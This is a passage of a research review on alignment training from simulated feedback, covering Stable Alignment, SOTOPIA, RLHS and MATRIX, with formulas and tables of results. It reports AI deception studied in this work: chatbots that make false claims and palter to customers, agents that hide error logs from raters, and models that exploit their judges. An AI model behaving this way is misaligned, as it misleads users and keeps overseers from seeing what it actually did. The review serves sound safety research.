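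Imitation alone does about as well as DPO on the standard test, so most of the advantage there comes from Realignment. Realignment's training prompts have the same form as the adversarial test prompts (a question with a bad answer attached), so some of the rise from 6.59 to 8.23 on that test probably comes from practice with the format. Practice can't explain the whole rise, since Realignment also added 0.79 points on the standard test, where the prompts contain no bad answer.

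The Sandbox questions came from the same Anthropic dataset as the main test. Liu and colleagues excluded the test questions from the simulation, and the model also improved on tests from other sources. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model chooses true statements over common misconceptions, it scored 0.53, compared with 0.31 for the RLHF baseline.

A harder problem is that a 7-billion-parameter model was learning from much stronger ones. Some of those, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT, had been trained with RLHF, so human preferences reached the student indirectly. When Liu and colleagues used agents that had never been trained against a reward model, such as text-davinci-002, the score on the standard test barely changed (7.31), so GPT-4 was evidently not essential. But the benefit shrinks when the student is already strong. The larger of two PaLM 2 models from Google improved from 7.33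 to 7.55, while plain LLaMA improved from 4.34 to 7.30. We would expect this pattern if the student is mostly catching up with its teachers.

An ablation in the appendix comes closest to separating the effect of the community from that of the teachers. Liu and colleagues generated the training data with a single agent instead of the society, and training on it raised Alpaca's score on the standard test from 5.49 to 7.22. This was 93% of the improvement achieved with the full society, and the remaining 0.13 points could be chance on a test of 200 questions. The society mattered more on a test that uses toxic prompts, where higher scores are better. The score rose from 10.6 to 11.5 with one agent and to 13.7 with the full society, so the single agent accounted for only 29% of the gain.

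Even that gap may not come from having peers. Liu and colleagues attribute the lone agent's weaker result to having no chance to improve during the simulation, so the ablation removed both the neighbours and the chance to improve. To separate the two, the study needed a control in which a single agent criticises and rewrites its own answers, as in Constitutional AI.

The simulated norms were also static, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and publicly available models may mostly reproduce mainstream judgments. Interaction wouldn't fix either problem by itself. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that repeatedly chooses between completing its task and observing a rule of conduct, and keeps count of which choice its environment rewards. With enough experience, the agent makes whichever choice the environment rewards, so a badly designed environment socialises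 it as effectively as a good one. An agent socialised by language models would therefore learn those models' judgments.

The agent can also lose what it has learned. Suppose that in 100 conflicts between good conduct and the task, its environment rewarded good conduct 80 times and the task 20 times. After 60 more conflicts that reward only the task, the counts are equal. With twice the initial experience, this would take 120. An agent with limited memory loses the norm sooner, because old cases drop out as new ones arrive. Brennan and colleagues tested the idea only on small neural networks, so it is unclear how far it applies to language models. Still, it is a reason to test whether social training survives training on tasks with checkable answers, which developers often use for assistants.

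### Agents with goals of their own

Agents in the Sandbox comment on single answers, while in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment for social tasks, two agents hold a whole conversation, each with a private goal. In one task, Sam wants to persuade Mia to join a trip after she declined the first invitation. The agents can speak, make gestures, take physical actions or leave.

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used this environment to train Mistral-7B, another small open model. GPT-4 wrote 100 social tasks for each round of training, and pairs of agents acted out each task ten times with different characters. GPT-4 then scored how fully each character had reached its goal, from 0 to 10. Mistral-7B first learned to imitate the highest-scoring conversations between GPT-4 agents. It then held its own conversations and learned from the ones GPT-4 scored highest.

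The training signal therefore measures whether a character got what it wanted, not whether it treated the other person well. Sam can score highly even if he wears Mia down with a misleading story about the trip. Wang and colleagues tested for harm in a scenario where one character wants to injure someone. The fully trained model went ahead in 44% of runs, the same as GPT-4 and down from 100% for the original Mistral. This is encouraging, but it comes from nine runs of one scenario, and the model trained only to imitate GPT-4 went ahead every time.

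The successor, *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), rewards each remark separately, because a score for a whole conversation doesn't show which remarks helped. GPT-4o reads the finished dialogue and gives each remark a share of the credit between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues multiply this share by the conversation's score to get the remark's reward, so a remark with a share of two thirds in a conversation that scored 9 gets 6. They calculate rewards this way for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge, then rescale the three results and average them. They train a reward model to predict this average from only the conversation so far, then use it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning.

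Reinforcement learning improved on imitation only when GPT-4o graded each remark with access to the whole dialogue. The goal score was then 7.81, compared with 6.76 for imitation alone. When GPT-4o graded each remark without access to what came after it, the score was 6.69.

Those scores come from GPT-4o, however, and people gave lower ones. The table shows goal scores on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios. The 2024 study used GPT-4 as the model judge and the 2025 study used GPT-4o, so the gaps are comparable only within a study.

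| Study and agent | Model's score | People's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| 2024: SOTOPIA-π | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| 2025: SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| 2025: reinforcement learning on the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| 2025: SOTOPIA-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

GPT-4 rated SOTOPIA-π nearly as highly as itself, but human raters scored it almost a full point below GPT-4. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4's scores and human scores widened as training went on, a pattern typical of over-optimisation.

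Yu and colleagues deny that their gains come from exploiting the judge. The gains held up with five conversation partners and five model judges, and people also preferred the new agent. GPT-4o's scores also correlated more strongly with human scores for SOTOPIA-RL (0.87) than for SOTOPIA-π (0.67), although a judge can rank conversations correctly and still score them all too high. These are good reasons to think that the agent improved, but by less than GPT-4o's scores suggest. GPT-4o rated it 0.97 points higher than SOTOPIA-π, while people rated it 0.48 points higher. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards to the goal reward raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 points and the human score by only 0.09.

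Yu and colleagues also argue that the method goes beyond copying GPT-4o, because the trained agent outscored GPT-4o by 7.17 to 6.97 on the hard scenarios. But GPT-4o did the scoring, and the agent had trained on rewards derived from GPT-4o's judgments, so it could have scored higher by learning what GPT-4o rates highly.

### Groups against single judges

Several peers might give better feedback than a single judge because some of their errors cancel out, or because they correct each other's errors by exchanging arguments. Researchers have tested both ideas since 2025, mostly on questions with known answers.

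Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine models from seven families shared their errors when they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. They were unanimous on about a third of the items, and 9% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. At the same correlation, a society of 100 agents would be worth about 2.5 independent judges. The true figure for the Sandbox may be lower still, because all the agents in a society ran on the same model and differed mainly in their memories.

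On the first dataset, Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A panel can still help a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, since the nine judges averaged only about 67.5% on the first dataset. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that judge whether an answer is correct. The best jury of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points but cost three times as much to run.

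People seem to benefit more than models from judging in groups. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had human and model judges assess claims about unfamiliar technologies after reading arguments for both sides. With weighted voting, the accuracy of human groups rose from 46% before they read the arguments to 65% afterward. No method of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy. Liu and colleagues' premise may therefore hold for people but not for groups of models.

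Letting models talk to one another can make their judgments worse. When Carro and colleagues had copies of one model deliberate, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. In *SLMJury*, no debate among judges did better than its strongest member, because a judge that had been right could adopt another's confident but wrong verdict. This is a risk for methods that train on the outcome of a discussion. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), for example, copies of a model debate a question, and one version of the method uses DPO to favour reasoning that supports the majority's answer over reasoning that supports the minority's, which reinforces the wrong answer when the majority is mistaken.

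Earlier results were more favourable. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) cites ChatEval, a 2024 system in which several models discuss the quality of an answer. Its verdicts correlated with human judgments about 10 to 16% better than those of a single model. But a discussion uses far more computation than a single verdict, and *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) points out that ChatEval and similar work did not account for this difference.

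Studies that do allow for it find that most of the benefit disappears. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents answered questions over three rounds of discussion. Across 23 models, discussion beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points on the three tasks that left room for improvement. Taking the most common of nine independent answers from one model did at least as well, and nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares discussion with a single model that repeatedly corrects its own work. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, self-correction matched or beat discussion for all three models tested. This comparison is close to the control missing from Stable Alignment, although it concerns test questions rather than training data about conduct.

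*MADIAVE* (2025) is one exception. It gave each method ten calls to GPT-4o to infer unstated attributes of products, and discussion was right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote. *RedDebate* (2025), which studies unsafe answers, is the exception most relevant to Stable Alignment. With the same number of output tokens, a group that discussed its answers for three turns was safer than a model that criticised and revised its own, and groups with a memory made steadily fewer errors from round to round. Discussion may help more with safety than with arithmetic because one agent can easily overlook a danger that another points out, whereas a sum doesn't need a second point of view. That would also fit Liu and colleagues' ablation, in which the society added little to general helpfulness and harmlessness but a good deal on toxic prompts.

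## Simulated outcomes: rating an answer after its consequences

In the example of the brother and the engagement party, raters give immediate feedback, judging an answer before the brother acts on it. To give hindsight feedback, they would wait until they knew, from real events or a simulation, whether his sister had given in after a week or stopped speaking to him.

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) trains on hindsight feedback without exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version July 2026), a simulated user talks to the assistant and decides what to do. A world model then predicts the outcome of that decision, and a rater who knows the predicted outcomes compares two conversations. The rater's choices become preference data, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same.

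### Foresight and hindsight

Suppose the conversation ends at time $k$. The world then passes through states $s_t$ while the user takes actions $a_t$, and the user's utility over the next $N$ steps is

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r$ is the value of each step to the user, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

A rater at time $k$ cannot observe any of this and can only form an expectation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let $EU(s,z)$ be the utility to expect if the world is really in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$. The foresight value takes the average over the states that the user believes in:

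$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}\,[\,EU(s,z)\,]$$

The hindsight value takes the average over the states that a world model predicts without having seen the assistant's answer:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[\,EU(s,z)\,]$$

The state of mind $z$ belongs inside $EU$ in both formulas, because advice is supposed to work by changing what people do. In the foresight value, $z$ also determines the belief $b(z)$, so the assistant can raise this value by making the user more optimistic, even if nothing in the world has improved. Using a separate annotator doesn't solve the problem, because the annotator's beliefs also come from reading the conversation. The assistant's words can affect the hindsight value only through what the user does next.

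### A television without 8K resolution

In one of Liang and colleagues' test cases, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three models has it. None of them does, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two of the models had 8K, while one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

Liang and colleagues set the customer's utility at 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacks the required feature. For a suitable purchase, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

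Suppose the false answer leaves the customer 90% sure that the cheaper of the two televisions has 8K. The foresight value of buying it is $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8$. The true answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0. If these values act as rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, raters giving immediate feedback prefer the false answer 69% of the time. Once raters learn that the television has only 4K resolution, the false answer is worth −1, and they prefer the true answer 73% of the time.

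More generally, if the customer's confidence is $q$, the foresight value of buying is $2q-1$, which is positive whenever $q$ is above one half. The chatbot can raise $q$ by making a firmer claim. The hindsight value is $2e-1$, where $e$ is the probability that the world model assigns to the television having 8K. The chatbot's claims don't affect $e$, because the conversation isn't an input to the world model. Even if the world model is slightly wrong and puts $e$ at 10%, the false answer still has a hindsight value of −0.8. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the world model can be inaccurate, and can even be the assistant's own, without giving the assistant a reason to create false hopes.

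Hindsight feedback does not always favor honesty, because it rewards whatever leads the user to a good outcome. It does not penalize the chatbot for a false statement that happens to lead the customer to the right television.

### Training on simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of advice: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Every conversation covered three options, each with a price and eight features. The information given to the chatbot could list a feature as present or absent, or leave it unspecified. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, played the customer, the judge and the world model. As the customer, it talked to the chatbots of two shops, chose what to buy, and indicated which shop's service was more satisfactory. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons per task to train two smaller Llama models, with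 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Most of the experiments used partial hindsight, in which the customer learns only whether the item they bought met the requirement. With "oracle" hindsight, the customer gets full information. The table shows the shopping results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, trains against a reward model.

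| Feedback and algorithm | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO, small world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

After PPO training on immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but at least 71% of them had bought something unsuitable. (The average utility was −0.71, and only unsuitable purchases have negative utility, so they must make up at least that share.) DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't keep searching for higher-scoring answers, did less damage.

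The small world model was the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. It predicted outcomes less accurately than the 70-billion-parameter model, but utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports the claim that the method can work despite prediction errors. Results on the restaurant and course tasks were in the same direction.

A utility of 0.18 is still modest. A chatbot that persuaded every customer to buy nothing would score 0, which is 80% of the way from −0.71 to 0.18. Most of the measured improvement could therefore come from preventing bad purchases rather than helping customers find good ones.

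In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group later examined how immediate feedback had changed the models. They varied the information the chatbot had about the cheapest item and recorded how often it claimed that the item had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
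|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training did not seem to make the model much worse at judging whether the feature was there. When asked directly in a multiple-choice format, it still gave probabilities that reflected the information it had, but what it told customers no longer matched those probabilities. Liang and colleagues call this "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth.

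The follow-up study also examined paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. An answer that paltered lowered the customer's utility by 0.49 on average before training and by 0.89 afterwards. A rater who only checks whether each sentence is true would miss paltering. The follow-up adds detail about the harm done by immediate feedback, but it reuses models from the RLHS experiments and does not retest the hindsight remedy. No independent group appears to have replicated RLHS.

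### Effects outside the shop

If the immediate-feedback model had become indifferent to truth in general, the change should also appear in tests unrelated to shopping. Liang and colleagues trained both versions of the 8-billion-parameter model only on shopping conversations, then gave them several standard tests. The table shows results from TrustLLM, a collection of trustworthiness tests.

| Measure | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
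|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on hallucination tests (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Answers that shift with the user's stated preference (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusals to reveal private email addresses (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The hindsight model also did better than the immediate-feedback model on TruthfulQA and on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains made-up information. On HaluEval's question-answering part, accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training on hindsight feedback. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so even 58% is not far above chance.

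The differences all point the same way, which is encouraging, but the effect on sycophancy is small. Compared with the original model, hindsight training reduced measured sycophancy by 0.018, and immediate feedback increased it by 0.015. The test also checks whether answers change with a stated preference, which is a narrower fault than telling a user that he is right about a quarrel. The increase in refusals could reflect better judgement about privacy or a general habit of disclosing less, and one of the failures described below suggests that the model acquired such a habit.

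### The study with 200 people

The utilities in the training experiments depend on decisions by a simulated customer, so Liang and colleagues also tested the two 8-billion-parameter models with 200 people recruited online. Each person took part in one shopping scenario. They received a product requirement, questioned a chatbot trained on either immediate or partial hindsight feedback, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

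| | Immediate feedback ("RLHF") | Hindsight feedback (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two models' first ratings hardly differed, so a company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have found nothing wrong with the "RLHF" model. Once people learned the outcome, its rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS model's rating did not change. The first rating correlated significantly with the utility of the decision only among users of the RLHS model, so for that model, satisfaction at the end of the chat was a better guide to whether the advice had helped.

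Utility also rose well above zero this time, so the RLHS model must have helped some people make good purchases and avoid bad ones.

The "RLHF" label is misleading, however, because both models learned from Llama-3.1-70B's choices rather than human ratings. The comparison is therefore between two versions of RLAIF. Using the same judge for both is a good way to isolate the effect of timing, but it does not establish that immediate ratings from real customers would have done as much damage.

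Liang and colleagues checked the judge against people. In ten scenarios, 30 participants each compared two shops, and the majority agreed with the model every time. The model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement. A judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

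The main study also used only ten scenarios, with ten people assigned to each chatbot in each scenario. Participants chose from a short menu of questions with prewritten replies, so they couldn't ask the chatbot whether it was sure or catch it in a contradiction. Everyone who asked a chatbot the same question in the same scenario saw the same reply. The reported p-value for utility, $4\times10^{-8}$, matches a calculation that treats the 200 participants as independent. They are independent as shoppers, but how well the results show the models' general behavior depends on the number of scenarios. The advantage was consistent across the ten scenarios, so it is unlikely to come from one or two unusual cases.

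The consequences were also easy to reveal. No one spent their own money or lived with the television, and the study took about five minutes. The purchase met the requirement if the television had 8K resolution, which is a matter of fact. The brother might not know for months whether he chose well, and he and his sister might disagree about it even then.

### Outcomes that the rater cannot see

Hindsight only helps with consequences that the rater gets to see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what agents learn from RLHF when raters see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent has to install software on a user's computer. The rater sees only the log, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of it. If the installation fails and the log contains no error, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or hid the failure.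 A rater who rarely suspects concealment will prefer the clean log, so the agent learns to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent earns more reward by making the rater overestimate it more. They also describe the opposite fault, overjustification, in which an agent performs worse in order to show the rater that it did the task. In a second example, a successful installation prints no message by default. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

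They prove that RLHF with partial observation leads to at least one of these faults whenever its best policy differs from the truly best one. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. For any policy, let $J$ be its true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the return that the rater believes it has. If $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate, then

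$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^+-E^-$$

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy but a lower $J$. Its $E^+-E^-$ must therefore be higher, so it makes the rater overestimate it more or underestimate it less. For example, suppose the truly best policy is worth 5 but appears to be worth 4, while the policy RLHF selects is worth 3 but appears to be worth 6. The difference between apparent and true value is −1 for the best policy and +3 for the selected one. The result also applies to DPO.

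One possible remedy is to model what the rater believes after seeing the log and correct for it, but sometimes the necessary information is missing. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. A learner can therefore infer only an average value for these two cases from the rater's choices, and it could conclude that suppressing errors is desirable. In four small tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three of them, but Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

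Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from Lang's. Lang's raters missed something that had already happened, whereas a rater in an advice task cannot yet know what will happen. But with partial hindsight, the rater has Lang's problem, because the customer learns only about the item they bought.

Liang and colleagues report a failure that shows the effect. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both have them, and the racks are unspecified for Option C ($584). The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only A was suitable. The customer bought A, which met the requirement, and partial hindsight gave them no reason to complain. Their utility was 770/950, or 0.81, and they never found out about B. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the chatbot's statement was also false. Revealing the facts about all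 three dishwashers would have exposed it. A developer can do that in a shop with three items, but can't list everything the brother might have done.

Real consequences can be hidden too. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely tells them it is growing. Waiting for the outcome before asking for a rating does not help if people learn about the outcome from the system itself.

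### When the world model is wrong

In the television example, the chatbot cannot change $e$, the world model's probability that a given television has 8K, but it can choose which television to recommend. Suppose the world model wrongly estimates $e$ at 90% for every television from one brand. Selling one of them is then worth 0.8 in training, as much as convincing a gullible customer was worth under immediate feedback. The chatbot will learn to steer people toward that brand, which it can do by making false claims.

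If the world model doesn't see the conversation, the assistant can't persuade it to predict a better outcome, but can still exploit predictions that are already too optimistic. As with simulated raters, a consistent bias does more harm than random errors. The experiment with the small world model tested lower accuracy, but not this kind of bias.

A world model could easily be biased about personal advice. If it predicted that quarrels between siblings would end in forgiveness whatever anyone did, both answers would lead to the same happy ending, and the rater would go back to choosing the more pleasant answer. Hindsight feedback would then seem to reflect the results of the advice but contain no information about them.

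Outside a shop, it is also harder to keep the prediction independent of the assistant's answer. The world model can predict whether a customer will be happy with a television using only the purchase and the television's features. Predicting how the sister will react depends on what her brother says to her, so if the assistant drafted his message, the input must include the assistant's own words. The assistant would then score well with a message that the language model favors more than a hurt sister would, which again gives it an incentive to influence the prediction. In RLHS, the rater still reads both the conversation and the outcome, so the tone of an answer can affect the rating directly.

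World models can also become less reliable during training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model learns to propose improvements to other language models, and a world model predicts how well each proposal will work. The researchers carried out a sample of proposals at each stage and compared the real results with the predictions. A fixed world model gave useful feedback at first but became less reliable as the proposing model changed. Giving advice is a very different task, but an assistant in training would also start to recommend things that its world model had rarely encountered.

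### Outcomes that take months

Liang and colleagues prove a result about how long the hindsight has to be. If a rater sees the first $N$ steps after the conversation, the difference in utility between two answers can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards for one step. The error shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows, so with enough hindsight the rater's choices come as close as we like to those of someone who has seen everything.

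The rater can need a long period of hindsight. Suppose each step is a month, rewards range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. After a year of hindsight, the difference could still be wrong by 2.5. If one answer is better by 1, a year is therefore too short to guarantee that the rater can tell, but two years is enough because the possible error has fallen to 0.72. This is a worst case, and much of what matters will often happen sooner. But the formula doesn't account for mistakes by the world model, and there are more opportunities for them in a longer simulation. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a world model may not capture processes with many stages.

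The alternative is to wait for the real outcome. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model for Meta that rewrites ads. They took past ads that differed only in text, treated the version with the higher click rate as the preferred one, and trained a reward model on these pairs. In a ten-week experiment with about 35,000 advertisers, those with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those with a version trained only to imitate good examples.

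This is a large field test of training on what people actually did, but clicks are still a kind of immediate feedback. People click because of what they expect to find, so an ad that promises too much can attract more clicks and disappoint more buyers. Jiang and colleagues say that the true goal was purchases, but they trained on clicks because they found purchases too rare and noisy, even with Facebook's volume of data.

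Researchers have trained on delayed outcomes more directly in forecasting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast real events using only information from before each event, and scored its probabilities once the result was known. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, improved by 27%. The model also beat a Qwen model seven times its size. *FutureWorld* (2026) does the same with live events. Its system stores each prediction, waits for the event, fills in the reward and trains on the completed record. Three open models improved over successive rounds.

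These studies show that a delay is no technical obstacle to training, but advice is harder than a forecast to score by its outcome. A forecast rarely changes the event, so one result can score every possible forecast of it. Advice changes what happens, and the brother can follow only one answer, so the developer never learns how the other would have turned out unless other people in similar situations received it.

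Comparisons between different people are noisy. Suppose answer B leads to a reconciliation 60% of the time and answer A 50% of the time. If one person gets each answer, B has the better result in 30% of pairs, A has it in 20%, and the other 50% are ties. Two in five decisive comparisons would then favour the worse answer. The main advantage of simulation over waiting for real outcomes is that a world model can start from the same quarrel twice and change only what the brother does. It can also repeat its predictions easily, so errors come much less from chance and more from bias.

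When an agent acts on a computer, the real consequence often arrives within seconds. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher model reassesses an action after seeing its result. A student model that has not seen the result then learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The result is real rather than simulated, but the method only works where the environment responds quickly and the response indicates how good the action was.

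OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was improving how it measures real-world usefulness over the long term. Such follow-ups could also improve simulated hindsight. A developer could ask a few hundred users, some months after a conversation, how things had turned out and compare their reports with the world model's predictions. This would be far too little data to train an assistant on, but it could reveal consistent errors in the world model's predictions, such as overestimating how readily sisters forgive.

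## Simulated effects on other people and on society

RLHS evaluates advice by how things turn out for the user. In the engagement party example, the brother could wait for an apology, get one and feel the advice had worked, while his sister still resented him. Two other methods simulate effects on people outside the conversation. MATRIX simulates a short scene around a single answer, and a framework from the University of Illinois projects the consequences of advice across groups of people over months or years.

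Both address a fault that *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) calls consequence-blindness. A model with this fault judges a request by how dangerous the wording sounds and gives too little weight to the consequences of complying. It refuses harmless requests that contain alarming words and helps with harmful ones that sound innocent.

### MATRIX: one model plays every part

A monopolylogue is a performance in which one actor plays all the characters. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, have a language model do this with the people and things that its answer might affect:

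1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It invents up to four roles that fit the question and the draft. They include the user, other people, and objects such as a bank or a calculator.
3. It splits the draft into steps, which the simulated user carries out one at a time. After each action, a "social modulator" (the same model with different instructions) checks that the action is possible, updates the objects, notes any harm and decides which characters would find out. Those characters react, and the scene runs for up to 12 actions.
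4. The modulator summarises what happened, and the model rewrites its draft with the summary in view.

Suppose the draft tells the brother to wait for his sister to apologise. In the scene, he stops answering her messages. The modulator lets the sister see his silence but not the chat in which he asked for advice, so she might conclude that he doesn't care and complain to their mother. The simulation can include secrets and misunderstandings only because each character's knowledge is limited.

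The published prompts fit some problems better than others. They tell the model to include frontline workers, managers, government staff and ordinary civilians, roles that don't suit a family quarrel. To identify harm, the modulator judges whether an event hurts the user or conflicts with society's values. Although the method is meant to consider everyone's concerns, harm to the sister therefore counts only if the model regards it as a breach of those values.

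In Pang and colleagues' worked example, a user asks how to steal money from a bank. The model's first draft lists armed robbery, card skimming and online fraud. MATRIX then simulates a robber, a bank clerk and a police officer. The robber studies the bank's security, breaks into the vault and escapes, while the clerk tries to dissuade him and the officer investigates. The summary of the simulation describes danger to life, trauma, financial losses and a loss of trust in banks.

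Running a scene for every question would be far too slow. A 7-billion-parameter model took 3.5 seconds to answer on its own and 342 seconds with MATRIX. Pang and colleagues therefore ran the simulation on 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's RLHF data, then fine-tuned the same model on the revised answers and on dialogue from the scenes. The fine-tuned model answers without simulation in about 6 seconds. It is slower than the original model partly because its answers are longer.

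Training on the simulated scenes seems to help. The trained model beat the original in 93.3% of comparisons when its training data included the scenes, and in 85.2% when it didn't. Including them also preserves the model's ability to simulate. When Pang and colleagues ran MATRIX again on a model trained only on harmless answers, its win rate over the original fell from 89.3% to 21.4%, perhaps because a model that has only learned to refuse won't play harmful characters, such as a robber.

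### The theorem about Constitutional AI

Pang and colleagues also try to prove that MATRIX improves on Constitutional AI. They treat Constitutional AI as revision guided by one fixed critique that people wrote in advance. Let $\xi$ be the highest probability, over all possible questions, that this critique leads to a harmless and helpful answer. The theorem says that MATRIX is at least as likely to produce such an answer to every question if

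$$\sqrt{\xi} < 1-\sqrt{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

The proof needs three assumptions. First, all the critiques from a scene must together work at least as well as any one of them. Second, single critiques must not fall short of the full set by more than $\lambda$ on average. Third, MATRIX must have some chance of giving a good answer to every question. The proof also lets the number of interactions grow without limit, whereas the experiments stop at 12.

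In a long scene, the second assumption requires single critiques to succeed with an average probability of at least $e^{-\lambda}$. If this minimum is 90%, the condition becomes $\xi < 0.47$, meaning that the fixed critique must work less than 47% of the time on every question. Since the first assumption already makes the full set as good as its best member, the conclusion follows almost immediately from the two assumptions.

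Pang and colleagues say the condition is easy to satisfy because general rules are too abstract for a model to apply. But $\xi$ is a maximum over all questions, including harmless ones. If someone asks for a soup recipe and the draft is fine, nearly any critique will leave it fine, which puts $\xi$ close to 1. The theorem also omits a step of the real Constitutional AI, in which the model writes a new critique of each answer, as it did for the neighbour's wifi, so the case for MATRIX has to rest on the experiments.

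### Win rates and human ratings

The experiments used versions of Wizard-Vicuna, an open model without safety training. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 questions from each of four safety tests, with each pair presented in both orders. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the trained 30-billion-parameter model won and lost; the rest were ties. RLCD trains on pairs of answers that a model wrote under contrasting instructions.

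| Opponent | HH-RLHF | SafeRLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84 / 6 | 80 / 11 | 84 / 2 | 82 / 9 |
| Constitutional AI, revision only | 89 / 5 | 81 / 11 | 76 / 6 | 90 / 6 |
| RLAIF | 84 / 10 | 80 / 15 | 71 / 10 | 72 / 10 |
| Stable Alignment | 80 / 4 | 80 / 7 | 78 / 13 | 73 / 13 |
| RLCD | 66 / 21 | 62 / 18 | 44 / 41 | 50 / 33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 / 26 | 64 / 30 | 74 / 21 | 58 / 33 |

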